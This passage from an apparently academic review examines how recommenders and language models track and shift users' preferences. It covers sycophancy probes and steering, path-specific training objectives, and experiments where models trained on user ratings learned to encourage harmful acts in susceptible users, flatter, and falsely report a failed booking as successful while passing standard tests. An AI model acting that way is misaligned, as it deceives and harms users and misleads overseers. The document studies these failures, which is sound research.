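A variable's meaning is clearer when designers specify how it produces behaviour. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* for simulated users who repeatedly choose from a slate, a mix of items a recommender shows them. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and a user values an item more the closer it is to her preference.

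A transformer reads the past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preference. Since nobody can observe preferences directly, the training signal is how well the estimate predicts her next choice. The researchers assume this rule for how preferences lead to choices:

P(x | s, u) ∝ P(x in s) · exp(β x·u)

Here u is the user's preference, x·u is the value of item x to her, P(x in s) is the item's share of slate s, and β measures how reliably she picks what she values. The rule models users as noisily rational, so it plays the role of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner.

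The estimated preferences depend on this rule. Suppose a user is offered equal amounts of news and sport and picks news 88 per cent of the time. If β is 2, she values news one unit more than sport, but if β is 1, she values it two units more. Both possibilities predict the same choices, so collecting more of this data would not show which is right. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preference estimates can imply the same choices, but this caused little trouble in their simulation, where the estimator still did well with a somewhat wrong β. Larger errors in β reduced its performance more, but they also tended to make its predictions of choices worse, which designers could notice with real users.

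The dataset had 10,000 simulated histories of ten choices each, three quarters of them for training. The estimator predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation based on how the users' preferences really changed. It could also simulate how preferences would develop under a different recommender. The researchers treated the changes under a recommender that shows random items as "natural". They could also estimate a user's preferences before she used any recommender and simulate her history again from that point, but these counterfactual estimates were somewhat less accurate.

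They then used the estimator to train recommenders by reinforcement learning. The unpenalised recommender maximised the value of the chosen items under users' current preferences. The penalised one was also rewarded for the items' value under users' initial preferences and under the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. This weakens the incentive to change users' preferences but doesn't remove it, because current preferences still count. The table compares each recommender's true scores with the estimator's.

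| Preferences used to score the items | Unpenalised, true | Unpenalised, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Initial | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 14 per cent but made the chosen items much more valuable by users' original preferences. The estimator correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher, but it gave the unpenalised one more than twice its true total and got the sign wrong for preferences under random recommendations. It was least reliable for the unpenalised recommender, which designers would most need to detect, probably because that recommender pushed users into histories unlike any in the training data.

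The researchers made users more predictable in some parts of the circle so that manipulation would be rewarded. Even a recommender that optimized only for the next click moved preferences in the same direction as the far-sighted one, though less. As in the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, a system can change people without having an incentive to do so.

### An assistant that predicts the blueprint

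*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) learns from the correct goals instead of inferring them from choices alone. It plays an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows. Here the goal is a blueprint for a house in a version of Minecraft, and the assistant watches the person build and tries to help. The reward is 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

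The network takes the history of the game as input and has four outputs: the assistant's next action, the expected future reward, the person's next action, and the goal. For each of 1,100 positions, the goal output gives a probability to each of ten block types. In training, a program with a known blueprint θ plays the person, so the goal output can be trained against the true blueprint. Its loss is −log p(θ | h), which is large when the output gives the true blueprint a low probability given the history h.

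To choose an action, the system searches through possible sequences of moves and uses the goal output to estimate their rewards. If that output gives an empty position a 0.7 probability of being brick and a 0.3 probability of staying empty, placing a brick there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The search usually favours such moves over waiting.

The assistant built 27 per cent of the structure on houses it hadn't seen and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158. The best assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, built 7 per cent. Sixteen people then used the system and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections, for example by removing several wrong blocks after they had removed one. These results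 measure how much the assistant helped, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurately the network predicted the goal.

Predicting a person's goal doesn't help unless the assistant uses the prediction. When Laidlaw and colleagues added goal prediction to the training of their best PPO assistant, its share of the building work fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent. AssistanceZero, whose search relies on its goal predictions, did better.

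Yet when the researchers switched off the search after training, the assistant did just as well choosing its moves from the action output alone. The action output and the goal output are separate branches of the same network, so without the search, overwriting the predicted goal would not change what the assistant builds. To change the goal it acts on, designers would have to find the goal in the activations that the two branches share.

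The assistant also can't change the goal, because the blueprint stays the same throughout a game. The experiment therefore can't show whether a built-in goal would be safe from manipulation. The reward depends on the true blueprint, not on the person's approval, so fooling the person brings no reward. But Laidlaw and his co-authors warn that a variant that rewards the assistant only for its own blocks could give it a reason to stop the person from building.

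### How the variables do on the five tests

None of these experiments edited the variable and checked that the agent's other variables stayed the same, so the table covers only the remaining four tests. For these agents, the first test is whether the variable can be read from the agent more accurately than from a simple summary of the visible history.

| Variable | Reads more than a simple summary | Used | Complete | Includes the effects of actions |
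|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's speed (Mon-Williams and colleagues) | Unclear | Likely, from behaviour | Not tested | No |
| Opponent's strategy (Xie and colleagues) | Not tested | Likely, from performance | Not tested | Yes |
| User's preferences (Carroll and colleagues) | Unclear, but near the ceiling | Yes, by design | Yes, by design | Yes, with large errors |
| Builder's goal (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Not tested | Yes, during search | No | No, the goal is fixed |

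The recommender study does best, partly because its preference variable is in a separate model of the user rather than in the recommender. In that model, the past can affect a predicted choice only through the estimated preference. The variable is therefore complete, but it also absorbs everything else that affects choices. If a user clicks on a story because its headline misled her, the model cannot represent her false belief, so it treats the click as evidence of what she likes. The researchers note that their "preferences" are only a summary of behaviour at one moment, and that real preferences may depend on beliefs about the world.

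### Paying before training or after it

A designer who builds a variable for human preferences into an agent has to decide in advance what people might want. AssistanceZero allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, all of them arrangements of blocks. If a person wants to build the roof herself because she enjoys it, the goal output can't express that preference, and the assistant might finish the roof for her.

The designers also have to specify how people act on their goals. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human builder. The two that assumed people build nearly as well as possible predicted real people's actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The model they chose combined planning with imitation of five people in 18 recorded sessions. A new kind of task would need new recordings and probably a new model.

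For chatbots, they propose collecting many written task descriptions, having one language model play a user with one of these tasks, and having another judge whether the assistant completed it. This would cover many more goals than blueprints do. But each simulated user would start with a fixed task, so the assistant would get no practice with people whose wishes change during the conversation, the people a path-specific objective is meant to protect.

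Looking for a variable after training postpones these decisions. The Overcooked researchers didn't have to tell the agent which facts about its partner mattered, but they did have to guess that it tracked speed. They could check this guess only because the simulator recorded the true speeds, and no such record exists for real users' preferences. After a wrong guess, researchers only have to train another probe, whereas a wrong list of goals means training the system again. The method of Xie and colleagues falls between these approaches, since its designers know where the variable is but still have to work out what its eight numbers mean.

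Designers who build a variable for the user's goals into an agent may still have to search the agent for other information about the user. If a partner model can emerge in a network that wasn't designed to form one, the agent could also learn how patient its user is and increase its reward by wearing that patience down. One option is to keep the estimate of the user's goals outside the agent, as Carroll and colleagues do, and probe the agent for anything it has learned about the user that the estimate leaves out.

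## What sycophancy does and does not show

Sycophancy means adapting an answer to please or agree with the user, even when this makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse. It can look like an example of the problem that path-specific objectives address, in which a model tracks its user's beliefs or preferences and training teaches the model to exploit them because nothing protects them.

On this reading, sycophantic models represent their users' views, and protecting those views would remove the sycophancy. The evidence for the first claim varies with the kind of sycophancy, and the second is wrong for the most familiar kind, in which a model repeats an opinion the user already holds.

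### Giving up, echoing and flattering

The easiest kind of sycophancy to measure is giving up a correct answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly says the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus. The user replies that this doesn't sound right and asks if the model is sure. The model apologises and reverses its answer.

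Genadi and colleagues challenged Google's Gemma-3-4B on its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common mistakes. The model kept a correct answer in 31 per cent of cases, changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 21 per cent, corrected a wrong answer in 11 per cent, and stayed wrong in the rest. Because a changed answer can be a correction, they count only the share of initially correct answers that become incorrect, which was 40.7 per cent for Gemma.

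A model can also echo a user's opinions on questions that have no agreed answer. It might endorse the user's position, or explain a policy from the user's political perspective without openly endorsing anything.

Flattery, which researchers often call social sycophancy, concerns how users see themselves. The ELEPHANT benchmark tests whether a model comforts users when it should assess what they did, hedges when it should be clear, or accepts a flawed premise. It includes posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly.

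### Three explanations for one reply

Suppose a user skipped her brother's wedding, says he is overreacting, and asks if she was wrong. A model tells her she wasn't. It may have inferred that she thinks she was right and wants to be told so. It may have followed a surface cue, because comforting words often follow questions phrased like hers in its training text. Or it may agree with nearly everyone, because the people who rated its answers in training preferred agreement.

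These explanations can overlap, since ratings that favour agreement could teach a model to infer opinions or to follow cues. Only the first explanation requires the model to estimate what this particular user thinks or wants. If a model uses such an estimate, sycophancy should increase as it learns more about the user, and editing the estimate should change what the model agrees with.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) review some evidence from earlier work that training on human feedback contributes to sycophancy. They note that researchers can't yet say how much of it comes from that training and how much was already in the text that models learned from.

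### Knowing the user better

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models become more sycophantic when they know more about someone. Over two weeks, 38 US students sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models as context for new questions.

The sycophancy test used ten posts adapted from a Reddit forum that had judged each poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Without any context, the share of sycophantic replies ranged from 30 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini.

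The researchers compared three kinds of context: the student's own conversations, a memory profile (a summary of the student with an instruction to personalise the reply), and unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student. The table shows the change in sycophantic replies, in percentage points.

| Model | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
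|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +15 | +25 | no significant change |

For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, unrelated text increased flattery about as much as two weeks of real conversation. In the two models where researchers measured how accurately the model could describe the student's personality, that accuracy had no significant relationship with flattery. We would expect neither result if flattery depended mainly on knowing the user.

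Memory profiles had much larger effects on some models, including an increase of 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4. But the instruction to personalise may have encouraged agreement by itself, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the profile's. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of context about the student. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because the model produced gibberish and the researchers had to drop 55 per cent of the unrelated contexts and 38 per cent of the students' contexts.

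The results for echoing were different. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a policy on each of ten political topics, with and without a student's conversations in context. The students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each reply matched their own views. Context made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could work out the student's politics. When students rated the model's description of their politics as very accurate, its replies matched their views more closely than when the model declined to guess, by 0.4 points for Claude and about 0.25 for GPT.

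This is fairly good evidence that some echoing depends on an estimate of the user's opinions. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't control what the students talked about. A student whose politics are easy to guess has probably used political language, and a model could continue in the same language without representing the student's opinions as such.

### Probes for giving in

Genadi and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to distinguish conversations in which the model gave up a correct answer from ones in which it kept it. They probed the attention heads, the feed-forward layers (which process each position in the text separately) and the residual stream (the running state that every layer reads and adds to).

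The probe on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6 per cent accuracy. But the labelled conversations included the model's second reply, so the probe could have scored well by recognising an apology.

Steering is a better test. The researchers pushed activations away from the directions the probes had found and measured the percentage of correct answers the models still abandoned, shown in the table.

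| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random directions, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe directions, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe directions, feed-forward layers | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe directions, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering the attention heads worked best in both models. On Llama, steering in random directions produced about a third of the reduction, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the heads in any direction. Steering Gemma's residual stream did nothing useful, although the probe there was almost perfect. Information that is easy to read may have little influence on behaviour, as with the grammatical properties that Elazar and colleagues deleted from BERT.

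The effect was generally smaller on other question sets. Steering reduced Gemma's rate from 52.0 to 44.4 per cent on one set of exam questions but only from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent on another.

The heads with the most accurate probes attended most to the later part of the conversation, including the user's disagreement and the model's apology. This fits the surface-cue explanation, though attention weights are only suggestive evidence. A user who asks "Are you sure?" expresses doubt about an answer but often doesn't indicate what they believe instead. A model can back down from its answer without estimating that belief.

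Sticking to an answer when challenged also seems to be distinct from answering truthfully. Earlier research had found a "truthful" direction that makes models more accurate. Steering Gemma along it improved both the first and second answers but did not change how often the model gave in. The truthful and sycophantic directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 across heads, so they overlapped little.

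### One direction or two

A language model may or may not use the same internal mechanisms when it gives in on facts as when it gives in on opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the two using two sets of conversations. In one, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it and the user pushes back. In the other, the user states a strong opinion, the assistant stays neutral and the user pushes back. The pushback came from the same ten phrases in both sets.

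They trained probes on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other, using activations from Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores are AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen sycophantic reply above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, so a probe that guesses scores 0.5.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
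| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The researchers also built a steering vector for each kind of sycophancy by subtracting the average activations for firm replies from the average for sycophantic ones. In Gemma, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and either one could change the rate of either kind by more than 60 percentage points. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the other vector changed it by only 19.

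Using the two Llama vectors separately, at different strengths, also worked better than combining them into one. The lowest rate of opinion sycophancy the researchers could reach without spoiling too many replies fell from 14 to 7 per cent.

The study tested only one model of each type, so the results can't show why Gemma and Llama differ. Baez and colleagues took the activations at the end of the reply, after the model had agreed or refused, so the directions may partly record the text it had just produced. They also acknowledge that the two sets of conversations may still differ in wording.

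### Agreeing is not a belief variable

Such a direction can't represent what the user believes, because the same vector applies whether the user's claim is about dinosaurs, taxes or anything else. In this respect, it resembles the router that Steele and colleagues found in stories.

Copying a direction from one conversation to another could show whether it is a direction for agreeing or a belief variable. Suppose two users ask for the capital of Australia in separate conversations, and the model correctly says Canberra. One user then insists on Sydney and the other on Melbourne. Copying a direction for agreeing might change whether the model gives in, while copying a belief variable should change which wrong city it accepts. None of these steering studies includes this test.

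Designers also couldn't use a direction for agreeing as the variable that a path-specific objective protects, because that variable must describe the user, and a tendency to agree is a property of the model. Reducing that tendency may be worthwhile, but it would change the model's behaviour without protecting the user's preferences or beliefs.

Other attempts to break sycophancy into parts have the same limit. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instructed Gemma-2 to play three kinds of agreeable character: one who values harmony, one who wants approval and one who fears conflict. A classifier given only the replies identified the condition 57.8 per cent of the time, while probes on the activations separated the characters perfectly. However, each character had different instructions, so the probes may have detected the instructions. Probes were still 96.7 per cent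 accurate in a version without character instructions, but the situations differed in that version. Removing the directions in the activations for the three characters changed the model's behaviour by less than 7 per cent.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) searched for features that strengthen steadily as a reply becomes more sycophantic. They had a model rewrite each reply in stages, from strongly anti-sycophantic to strongly sycophantic. Automatic labels for the features they found in Llama-3.1-8B mention grandiose claims, honorific greetings and submissive characters in role-play. These labels describe the manner of a reply rather than its reader's opinions. Even the replies meant to be neutral leaned towards sycophancy, which is consistent with a general tendency to agree.

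### Assuming that the user wants reassurance

The best internal evidence that a user model underlies sycophancy concerns what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their assumptions about the person who wrote a message. On messages that tend to provoke flattery, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers.

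They then had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions. They expected six to increase sycophancy, such as the assumption that the user is in the right or wants validation or emotional support. They expected the other three to reduce it, such as the assumption that the user wants information. They trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, averaged over the message. Because these activations came only from the message, an apology in the reply couldn't have improved the probes' predictions.

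Steering along the probes' directions changed the replies mostly as expected. Weakening the assumption that the user wanted validation or emotional support made replies less emotionally validating. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help had the same effect, and also made the models slightly less likely to accept a flawed premise. The researchers report the correlation between steering strength and sycophancy across nine strengths. It measures how consistently sycophancy rose or fell, so it can be close to 1 even when the change is small.

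Cheng and colleagues also steered directly along directions for sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy too, but in the worst case it lowered the quality of the replies, as scored by a separate model, by more than half. Steering the assumptions lowered quality by about 10 per cent at worst. They take this difference as a sign that the assumptions mediate sycophancy, meaning the model first assumes the user wants validation and then supplies it.

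That interpretation is plausible, but the experiments allow others. A probe could learn to predict one model's scores from another model's activations, and the smaller Llama's activations predicted the larger model's scores better than its own. The probes may therefore be detecting features of the message that any model would represent. By Garg's standard, they would need to outperform a classifier trained on the wording. When the researchers strengthened the direction for the assumption that the user wanted objectivity, the replies unexpectedly contained more hedging. Cheng and colleagues say that their results don't establish a unique internal state for an assumption, since the directions may capture correlated features of language.

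Steering these assumptions had little effect on factual sycophancy. This fits the evidence from attention heads, because whether a model gives up a correct answer may depend more on the user expressing doubt than on the model inferring that the user wants comfort.

If models do rely on an inferred wish for validation, they often infer it wrongly. Cheng and colleagues showed people messages written to seek validation indirectly. When the messages were addressed to another person, people identified a wish for reassurance or emotional support in 94 per cent of responses. When people imagined sending the same messages to an AI system, only 58 per cent expected that kind of reply. The two groups answered slightly different questions, which could explain part of the gap, but a second experiment with more closely matched questions found a difference in the same direction. The models' own scores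 for validation-seeking were high, as though users were talking to a friend.

In this kind of flattery, the model would be failing to track the user's preferences. It may have a preference variable, but one that represents what people typically want from another person. Making that estimate more accurate could reduce the flattery without changing the reward or protecting any variable.

### Training on users' own ratings

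Most chatbot training uses ratings from paid annotators, and the model usually has no information about them. These ratings can reward agreement in general, but they can't teach a model to exploit one annotator's weaknesses. Ratings from users can teach a model to exploit a particular user's weaknesses, because the conversation reveals something about the person giving the rating.

Williams and colleagues studied this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on its best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones. They used four settings:

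| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful | To encourage it |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion in a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |

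In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. The background information for the susceptible users suggested they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the targeting didn't rely on this cue.

Training on user ratings can therefore produce behaviour that depends closely on who the user is. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary chatbots became sycophantic in this way, because its simulated users came with clear cues about their character and the model was directly rewarded for learning them. The researchers didn't probe the model, so they can't rule out that it only learned to link certain descriptions to certain replies, without forming a richer picture of the user.

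The trained models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than before training, and when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, their scores did not change. A low score on those tests therefore can't rule out that a model manipulates a few people.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Making ordinary safety examples up to three quarters of the training data made the model look better on tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

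Williams and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with real users, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. They cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that training on human feedback can teach models to convince raters that wrong answers are right. The later work with 38 students and the steering studies examined models after training, so they can't confirm that training on real users' ratings leads to the same targeting.

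### Responding to an opinion someone already holds

A causal diagram shows which of these behaviours protection would change. A policy responds to a variable if setting that variable by hand would change the system's decision in some situation. The system has a response incentive for the variable if every optimal policy responds to it.

Everitt and colleagues give a graphical test for whether a response incentive on a variable is possible. The test removes the arrow into the decision from any observation that gives no further information about the reward once the other observations and the decision are known. A response incentive is possible if a directed path from the variable to the decision remains. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, so the best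 predictor responds to race without observing it. Gender gives no information about grades in this example, so the test removes its arrow. Removing the school from the inputs would eliminate the incentive to respond to race.

A user's opinion is in much the same position as race in this diagram. It influences the rating, and it also influences the model's reply through what the user writes. The reply cannot affect the opinion the user held when she wrote the message, so the model has no instrumental control incentive over that opinion.

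Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can either agree with a user's opinion about a new tax or give a balanced account. Users rate the balanced account 0.72 on average. They rate agreement 0.5 + 0.4c, where c is the user's confidence in her opinion, from 0 to 1. A user with a confidence of 0.8 rates agreement 0.82, so the model agrees with her. If the designers protect her opinion by scoring each reply as though her confidence had stayed at 0.8, agreement still scores 0.82 and the model still agrees.

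A path-specific objective is supposed to allow an assistant to echo a user who already likes agreement, because a frozen model of her preferences would reward the same reply. Most of the echoing in these studies is of this kind, including in the politics setting. The same applies to giving up a correct answer when the user already doubts it and would give a higher rating if the assistant backed down.

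The same applies to susceptibility. The model in the therapy setting gains by detecting which users will reward encouragement, and it doesn't need to make anyone more gullible. Preventing it from changing a user's gullibility, or the harmful desire she arrived with, would not remove that gain.

Designers can stop echoing by changing what the rating depends on. If graders checked only whether a reply was accurate, the user's opinion would add no information about the score, and the response incentive would disappear. Designers could instead hide the user's opinion from the model, but this would often make it less useful. A tutor, for example, needs to respond to what a pupil has misunderstood, so its designers should want it to have a response incentive over the pupil's beliefs.

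### Changing what the rater believes

The booking assistant is a different case, because it gains by changing the user's mind. Its message affects whether she believes the booking succeeded, and that belief affects her rating and therefore the assistant's reward. The assistant can therefore have a control incentive over her belief.

Suppose the user rates a false claim of success 0.9 and an honest report of the error 0.3. The variable to protect is her belief about the booking, so the designers score every reply as though she had read a default message that copies the tool's error. The false claim now gets the rating of someone who knows that the booking failed, perhaps 0.1, and the honest report scores higher.

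If the default were silence, she might assume the booking had gone through. Both replies would then be scored as though she believed that, and the honest one might have no advantage.

Designers would also have to protect a belief about the facts rather than her belief that the reply was good. Her rating mostly expresses the second belief, so if designers held that belief fixed, every reply would score about the same, as in the vault example without an audit.

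The filtered assistant, which discouraged trips, shows why protecting one variable may not be enough. It could make the user less keen to travel instead of convincing her that the booking had succeeded. The designers would also need to protect her desire for the trip and any beliefs about the weather that the assistant might use to weaken it. In the advice setting, the model can raise its later ratings by getting the user to try something that will please her in the short term. The relevant variables there are her intention to try it and her beliefs about the harm.

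A flattering reply may respond to a person's belief or change it. If the woman who skipped the wedding is sure she was right, a model that agrees is responding to her belief. If she is uncertain, its reassurance may change her view of what she did, and she may rate the reply highly because she feels better. The designers would then need to protect her belief about whether she acted wrongly, and perhaps her mood. Protecting her mood would also remove the model's credit for comforting someone who needs it.

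### When agreement adds up

Agreement could also raise later ratings by making users more confident in their views. In the tax example, a user whose confidence is 0.5 would rate agreement 0.70 and a balanced account 0.72, so a model trained only to maximize the current rating gives the balanced account. Suppose that agreeing once raises her confidence to 0.75, so that she would rate agreement 0.80 on the next message. The ratings would then total 1.50 for agreeing twice and 1.44 for two balanced accounts, so a model trained to maximize the total learns to agree.

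Protecting her confidence in the opinion works this time. If the designers hold it at 0.5, agreeing twice earns only 1.40, less than the balanced accounts earn. Her confidence is a belief variable if the opinion is about what the tax will do, and closer to a preference variable if the opinion is about what the tax should achieve.

This incentive requires training that credits a reply for its effect on later ratings. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and didn't increase harmful behaviour significantly compared with one or two steps. They expect longer-term manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

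There is some evidence that sycophantic replies affect people. Cheng and colleagues cite their earlier experiments, published in *Science* in 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They also analysed eight very long conversations from six people whom chatbots had drawn into delusions. Three models scored these conversations for the assumption that the user wanted support or validation. As the conversations went on, the scores rose for two models and fell for the third. Such scores can't show whether the chatbot's replies changed the person or followed a change already under way.

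As in the recommender simulations, a user's views can also drift even when the model has no incentive to change them. If her confidence in the tax opinion starts at 0.6, agreeing earns a reward of 0.74 on the first message, slightly more than the balanced account, so the model agrees. Holding her confidence at 0.6 when computing the reward wouldn't change that choice, and her confidence would still rise as a side effect.

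## Putting a located variable into a training objective

In the tax example, protecting the user's confidence meant using 0.5 instead of 0.75 in the reward calculation. With a real assistant, designers would have to read the user's confidence from a network, work out how it would have changed anyway, and build a reward that takes the result as an input.

### From a reading to an update

Suppose designers have located a preference variable z. To train the assistant on a single message, they would:

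1. Read z from the activations before the assistant writes the message.
2. Predict how z would develop over the coming turns under a default policy. The predicted values are the baseline, z̄.
3. Simulate the rest of the conversation after a candidate message, keeping the simulated user's preferences at z̄.
4. Compute the reward for each turn using z̄, and add up the rewards.
5. Update the assistant so that candidates with higher totals become more likely.

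The designers assume the assistant follows its current policy in the turns after the message. They repeat the calculation at the next message with a new reading.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the same method gives ordinary reinforcement learning if designers draw z̄ from what the assistant would really do to the user. They also rule out a baseline that depends on the assistant's current policy, because the standard convergence results would no longer apply.

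Preferences affect what people say as well as the ratings they give, so the simulated user must read a persuasive message and then reply as if it hadn't persuaded them.

### A nudge over two turns

In a two-turn example, an assistant gets a reward of 6 each turn for serving a user's present taste. It could instead use the first turn to nudge her towards something easier to provide, for a reward of 4. If her taste shifts, it gets a reward of 10 in the second turn.

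| Plan and scoring | First turn | Second turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her taste | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Nudge, ordinary reward | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Nudge, taste held at its baseline | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Nudge, variable misses part u of the gain | 4 | 6 + u | 10 + u |

Under ordinary training, the nudge scores 2 points higher than the alternative. Holding her taste at its baseline removes the 4 points gained by shifting it, so the nudge scores 2 points lower.

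The located variable might cover only some of what changed, such as which topics she likes but not her growing habit of asking for more. If the missed part is worth u, nudging earns 10 + u and wins whenever u exceeds 2. To prevent this, the variable has to capture more than half of the gain.

That fraction depends on how much reward nudging loses in the first turn and how many later turns it raises reward. If nudging earned 5 in the first turn instead of 4, the variable would have to capture more than three quarters of the gain. If the shifted taste lasted for ten more turns instead of one, the gain would be 40 and the loss still 2, so the variable would have to capture more than 95 per cent. So a variable that is good enough for short exchanges may be useless for an assistant that people talk to every day.

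*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) states that removing an incentive over one variable matters in practice only if no other variable acts as its proxy. The usual scores for probes don't measure whether such a proxy exists. A probe could predict a preference very accurately and still miss the part of the preference change that raises the reward.

### What designers could use today

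More tools exist for reading the current value than for any other step. Decoders and user vectors already recover some of a model's assumptions about its user, though mostly about demographics and attitudes. With a fixed-state baseline, designers could use the reading directly and skip the prediction.

To predict how preferences would develop, designers first have to choose a default behavior for the system. In their recommender study, Carroll and colleagues wanted to know how a user's preferences would change if she knew about all the available content and fully controlled her own development. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they settled for a recommender that shows random items. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent, since random messages would be nonsense. Its designers might choose a brief factual reply, or whatever an older model would have said, and each choice would give a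 different baseline.

The biggest missing piece is a trusted simulator of how people's preferences change. Williams and colleagues used language models to play users in their training experiments. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for most of the simulated feedback but switched to GPT-4o-mini in the advice setting because the smaller model wasn't realistic enough. They consider the feedback plausible for at least some minorities of users, but not representative of users in general. In the advice setting, they also specified that users who try the harmful activity enjoy it, a set-up they call unrealistic. That was reasonable for testing whether training produces manipulation, but it wouldn't work for computing a baseline, because the designers would be writing down the change in preferences that they needed to predict.

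Learning the changes from records of behaviour is more promising. The estimator in the recommender study did this, but the records came from simulated users, whose preferences followed a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues warn that modelling real users could take much more data, and more varied data. Designers could check such a simulator's predicted choices against real ones, but not its predicted preferences.

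Computing the reward requires a function that takes the user's preferences as a separate input. The recommender study's formula for the value of an item was such a function. A chatbot's reward model typically reads text and outputs a score, with no separate input for the baseline preferences z̄. Designers could describe these preferences in a judge model's instructions, or overwrite a preference variable inside the judge. Overwriting would require locating a variable in the judge as well as in the assistant, and both variables would have to pass the tests for use and isolation.

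The recommender study comes closest to a worked example of the whole procedure, but it added its baseline scores to the ordinary reward instead of replacing that reward with them. A path-specific objective would drop the term for users' current tastes.

Updating the assistant needs no new algorithm, since standard methods work with any score. Computing the score would take more computation than in the news simulation, where a short formula updated the table of preferences. A chatbot would need a simulated conversation for every candidate message, and another for the default if designers used a policy baseline. Training the assistant on the variable may also make the variable less accurate.

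### What experiments can measure

If designers could get the path-specific score from experiments on real users, they wouldn't need a simulator. Such experiments measure the total effect of a message well. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) trains language models on data from readers who were randomly assigned texts and gave numerical responses. Random assignment matters because readers otherwise choose what they see. For example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly.

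Their method multiplies each reader's response by the ratio

P(model writes the text) / P(experiment showed the text)

and averages the results. This gives an unbiased estimate of how readers would respond to the model's own texts. But the estimate counts everything a text does to its reader, so a text that earns a high rating by changing her mind gets full credit.

A path-specific score is the reward a candidate message would receive if the user had the preferences that the default message would have produced. For a single step, designers can estimate it by taking the preferences of a group that received the default, then finding how people with those preferences in a second group, which received the candidate, rate it. This works provided that no hidden factor affects both preferences and ratings.

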